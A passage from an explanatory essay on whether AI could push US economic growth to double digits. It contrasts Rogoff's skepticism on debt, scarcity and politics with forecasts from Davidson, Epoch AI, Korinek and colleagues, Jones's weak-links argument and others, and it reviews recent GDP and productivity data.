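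Wolfers thinks the United States must grow by about 6% a year for its debt to be sustainable. One way to reach this figure is to assume that all the debt eventually costs 5%, about the current yield on ten-year Treasury bonds. With a 3% deficit before interest, GDP would have to grow by 8% a year, or 6% after 2% inflation. According to Wolfers, economists who are excited about AI hope growth will rise from 2% to 3%, while some technologists expect 10% for a decade and others 50% a year. Wolfers would bet a million dollars, at even odds, that the United States will not average 6% growth over the next ten years.

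Higher rates take time to affect the whole debt, because the government pays the old rate on each bond until it matures. If a fifth of the debt matures each year, a one-point rise in market rates takes five years to affect all of it. If growth rises by a point at the same time, the debt ratio ends up about two points lower than if the whole debt had repriced at once. Rates could also rise before growth does, since companies borrow to build data centres before the data centres produce anything.

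Bessent has been giving up some of this protection. In the August column, Rogoff criticises him for buying back long-term debt and replacing it with short-term debt in the belief that long-term rates will soon fall. A Treasury that expected an AI boom to push rates up should instead lock in today's rates for as long as it can.

Growth could also exceed interest rates. Jared Bernstein, formerly President Biden's chief economic adviser, found this view reassuring for years, but he tells Krugman (2026), in *Jared Bernstein on Debt*, that he became more worried once the two rates looked much closer. Explosive growth could make the gap enormous. At 30% growth, a bond paying 3% would shrink by about a fifth relative to GDP every year, even if the government borrowed to pay the interest. New debt would carry higher interest rates, but those rates would have to rise almost as much as growth for the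 two to be close again.

Rogoff argues that debt crises have political causes. He told Patel that many countries got into trouble while growing faster than their interest rates, and that nobody defaulted "because of arithmetic". A crisis could also come before any growth from AI. 杨 reports in *哈佛经济学家Rogoff：美国需要一场“危机冲击”才能解决债务问题* that Rogoff named disruption from AI and cyberwar among the shocks that could set one off within five years. Debt could then slow growth, because countries can take five or ten years after a crash to settle who bears the losses.

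Rogoff is not sure that a crisis will come soon, and said in October that perhaps nothing would happen for 15 years. If the economy grew at 10% a year, the lower of Amodei's figures, for those 15 years, debt would fall from today's 100% of GDP to about 24%, provided the government paid the interest without borrowing more.

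## Economists who forecast faster growth, and where they disagree with him

Unlike Rogoff, other economists have published models of how AI would affect growth, and a few of these models produce growth of 10% a year or more. Most of these economists share his view that AI will become very capable. They disagree with him and with one another about how quickly firms will use it and how much it will matter that some things remain scarce.

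### Building workers as well as factories

The modern argument for explosive growth starts with Davidson's 2021 report, which describes a research loop that depends on increasing returns. A company that builds a second factory and hires a second workforce will roughly double its output. If the new workers also find ways to improve both factories, output more than doubles. AI would let an economy build the workers as well as the factories.

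Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), then at the research group Epoch AI, named three ways AI could multiply growth by ten: increasing returns, very rapid expansion of the AI workforce, and a jump in output if firms automated a lot of work in a short time. They weighed nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and found that none decisively rules out explosive growth. But they did not think high confidence in it was warranted. Regulation and bottlenecks are also among Rogoff's main objections.

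Even full automation would not guarantee explosive growth. Suppose machines do all the work and nobody has any new ideas. Then:

growth rate = share of output invested ÷ capital needed per unit of yearly output − depreciation

If an economy invests 25% of its output, needs 3.5 units of capital per unit of yearly output, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, it grows by about 2% a year. To grow by 30%, it could need only about 0.7 units of capital per unit of yearly output, so its capital would have to produce output equal to its own value in under nine months. Software agents might be that productive, but power stations and mines are not.

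In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy in Asterisk, Besiroglu relied on the same historical precedent as Davidson and added that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. That is good evidence that people can build roads and factories quickly, but weaker evidence about how fast the richest countries can grow, since they have nobody to copy.

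### From AI capability to GDP

In September 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory published a model of the American economy up to 2030 through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in people believing that AI will transform the economy, though AI hardly does so in one of the model's three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues stress that the scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities.

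The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks and multiplies four numbers:

productivity gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI can affect × how often people use it on them × gain per use

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. (The gain per use, 0.45, is a logarithm and means AI makes the work 57% more productive.) GDP rises by more than 3% because automated work needs machines. Returns on capital go up, investment increases, and the capital stock becomes 14% larger than without AI.

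| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it on them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59% | 56% | 45% |
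| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP in the model grows by 2% a year, so the modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point. In the substantial scenario, growth would exceed the 4.7% reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

All three scenarios start from an estimate that, in mid-2026, AI can affect 14% of tasks and people use it a tenth of the time, or on 1.4% of all tasks. That share roughly triples by 2030 in the modest scenario and rises more than twentyfold in the extreme one. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek said that AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it, even if it can do amazing things. Rogoff's doubts are also mostly about adoption.

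Davidson's research loop plays almost no part in these results. In the model, research gets a given share of GDP, so an economy 32% larger does about 32% more research. That raises the growth of ideas only from 1.67% to 2.02% a year, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is just 0.6% larger. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the extreme scenario would probably come from AI systems that improve themselves, but the model takes that improvement as given.

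### Weak links

Charles Jones, one of the five authors, has also made the fullest argument for expecting slower gains. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), he accepts that machines may one day do every task, and that growth could then rise above the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years. But he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which ones to invert.

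The idea goes back to William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP while those with slow productivity growth expand. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. In a simpler model without weak links, growth in output per worker equals the growth of technology divided by one minus the capital share. If technology improves by 1% a year, automation that raised the capital share from 40% to 90% would raise growth from 1.7% to 10%. But two centuries of automation did not produce such a rise, and growth and the capital share were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

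How much weak links limit growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is zero, production needs tasks in fixed proportions, as each lorry needs one driver. Suppose this is true of the whole economy, and AI can do the tasks that take up half of all labour at no cost. The workers move to the remaining tasks and output doubles. Output cannot rise further until AI takes over some of those tasks too, however good AI gets at the first half. Doubling output adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth if it takes 10 years, and 2.3 if it takes 30.

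With an elasticity between 0 and 1 there is still a ceiling, but a higher one:

maximum output = (1 ÷ share of labour tasks people still do)^(1 ÷ (1 − elasticity))

| Labour tasks that become free | Elasticity of 0 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

This ignores the cost of machines and land. At an elasticity of 1 or more there is no ceiling. The answer depends heavily on the elasticity, and economists are unsure of it. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Most of the gain comes late. In the middle column, freeing the first half of the tasks doubles output, and freeing the next 40% multiplies it by another five. This is why Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

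Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this kind to American history. They found that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks, so the gains from automation come mainly from moving work to machines that keep improving. Their projections vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from the paper that put output 4% higher by 2040 and suggest a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, where everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

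### Whether automation can outrun its bottlenecks

A weak link limits output only until a machine takes it over. If the share of tasks that people do halved every five years, output would double every five years, or grow 15% a year, even if tasks could not substitute for one another at all. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, growth would be 32% a year. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast automation proceeds. To sustain this growth, the share of tasks left to people would have to fall from 2% to 1% as quickly as it fell from 100% to 50%, although the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate.

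Very fast growth could still arrive before that. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, a simulation called GATE produces annual growth above 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating 50 to 70% of them. These results are compatible with weak links. In the table, freeing 30% of tasks at an elasticity of 0.5 doubles output, and an economy that doubles in just under four years grows by about 20% a year. This source of growth would stop if automation then stalled.

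Automated research could prevent a stall, since AI that does AI research would speed up the automation of everything else. Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti leave out this kind of self-improvement. *Bayesian Investor* forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Korinek himself has written a paper with Davidson and others in which automated research causes explosive acceleration.

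Research has bottlenecks too. A drug trial has to wait for the disease to respond, and a new chip design needs a factory. Aghion and colleagues showed that Baumol's problem can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. Self-improvement seems most likely to overcome bottlenecks in software, where an experiment needs only computing time, and least likely to overcome them in construction and medicine.

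### The middle and the low forecasts

In their September 2026 essay, Moll and Imas examine the predictions of double-digit growth in rich countries. Their own baseline is growth of 4 to 5% a year, which doubles an economy every 14 to 18 years. That would be extraordinary for the United States, but it is closer to growth during the dot-com boom than to Amodei's 10 to 15%.

Wachter and Wachter base their growth estimate partly on the stock market. They ask what chance of a large AI boom would justify current share prices, and arrive at expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. If Rogoff is right that AI shares are in a bubble, investors have overestimated that chance and their growth estimate is too high.

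Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who is enthusiastic about AI, expects it to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth. That would still make the economy about 16% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be. He thinks that government, health care and education, which make up a large part of the economy, will be slow to adopt AI. Greg Mankiw, a colleague of Rogoff's at Harvard, expects growth to stay near normal.

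| Forecast | Growth per year | When | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Over 30% (world) | Possibly by 2100 | AI replaces human labour, including in research |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About ten times today's | Once AI can do most human work | The AI workforce expands rapidly |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15.4% | 2030 | AI does 30% of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest | 13% | 2040 | Everything improves as fast as chips |
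| Wachter and Wachter | About 7% | Long run | Share prices reflect AI's real prospects |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.4% | 2030 | AI does 12% of tasks |
| Moll and Imas | 4 to 5% | Coming years | Growth rises, but not to double digits |
| Cowen | About 0.5 points extra | Decades | Large sectors adopt AI slowly |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% | 2030 | AI does 4% of tasks |
| Mankiw | Near normal | Not specified | AI changes the trend little |
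| Rogoff | No number | "Eventually" | Shortages and politics slow the gains |

In these rows, Cowen and Mankiw say what they expect, while Korinek and colleagues work out what would follow from assumptions they do not endorse. Jones contributed to both the 15.4% scenario and the argument for weak links, which are consistent if AI spreads fast enough.

### Where Rogoff differs

Rogoff is close to Jones on timing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the lesson in its title from Jones's article. Like Rogoff, Jones holds this view while having great confidence in the technology. Rogoff clearly disagrees with anyone who expects 15% growth by 2030. Without a number from him, it is impossible to tell whether he disagrees with Moll and Imas.

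Rogoff also points to different scarcities. Jones's weak links are mostly tasks that only people can do, and they stop being weak links once machines learn to do them. Most of Rogoff's scarcities are physical or legal, and one of them, land, would remain even after AI had automated every task. Land is therefore a more lasting objection to explosive growth than anything in Jones's article, though it is unlikely to be what holds growth to 3% in 2030.

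Politics is the largest difference. Korinek and colleagues say that they omit political economy, catastrophic risks and disruption in financial markets, which are three of Rogoff's main worries. Yet their extreme scenario describes the conditions in which he expects a backlash. Unemployment among workers who started in office and professional jobs reaches 18%, and wages in those jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Total labour income is almost unchanged, so nearly all the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital. Voters seem very unlikely to let this happen over three and a half years without responding.

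The model allows a rough estimate of the damage if laws protecting office jobs halved the use of AI in the extreme scenario, from 60% of the tasks it can affect to 30%. The productivity gain would also halve, from about 14% to 7%, and GDP in 2030 would be perhaps 15% higher than without AI instead of 32%. The loss would be large, but the economy would still boom. To bring the extreme scenario down to the modest one, governments would have to block most uses of AI, and Rogoff has not argued that they will. His political argument is a better reason to lower the probability of very fast growth than to rule it out.

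### What the latest figures can show

American growth is strong but erratic. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. In 2026 it grew at 2.2% in the second quarter and 4.3% in the third. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter.

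Productivity figures are steadier over longer periods. The exchange operator CME Group lists growth of 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, though the government later lowered the 2025 figure to 2.1%. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a rise of only 2.1% over the year to that quarter. This is faster than the weak growth of the 2010s but far from a break with historical rates.

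Some of the GDP growth also comes from building AI rather than using it. Brown attributes part of the third-quarter strength to investment in data centres and software. A data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, whether or not the AI it later runs makes anyone more productive.

The figures are also too imprecise to test the low forecasts. The government first put third-quarter growth at 3.4% and a month later raised it by 0.9 points, which is more than the whole effect Cowen expects. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that much of the change in investment came from new data on software prices. If productivity growth varies by about one point from year to year for unrelated reasons, an extra half point would take about 16 years of data to detect clearly.

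GDP may miss part of what AI produces. In a paper described by the newsletter Import AI, economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada put the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025. They estimate that its quality-adjusted output is growing by roughly 2,600% a year, and call this growth "largely invisible" in GDP. But $250 billion is less than 1% of the American economy. Computers similarly became vastly more powerful while their falling prices kept their share of GDP small, as one would expect from Jones's argument.

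Growth of 10% or more has clearly not begun, but none of the main models predicted that it would have by now. The three scenarios in the paper by Korinek and colleagues are identical in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the data for 2028 and 2029 should be much more informative. Growth of 15% would be obvious within a quarter or two, and growth of 5% within a couple of years, but growth of 2.4% would be hard to distinguish from no effect.
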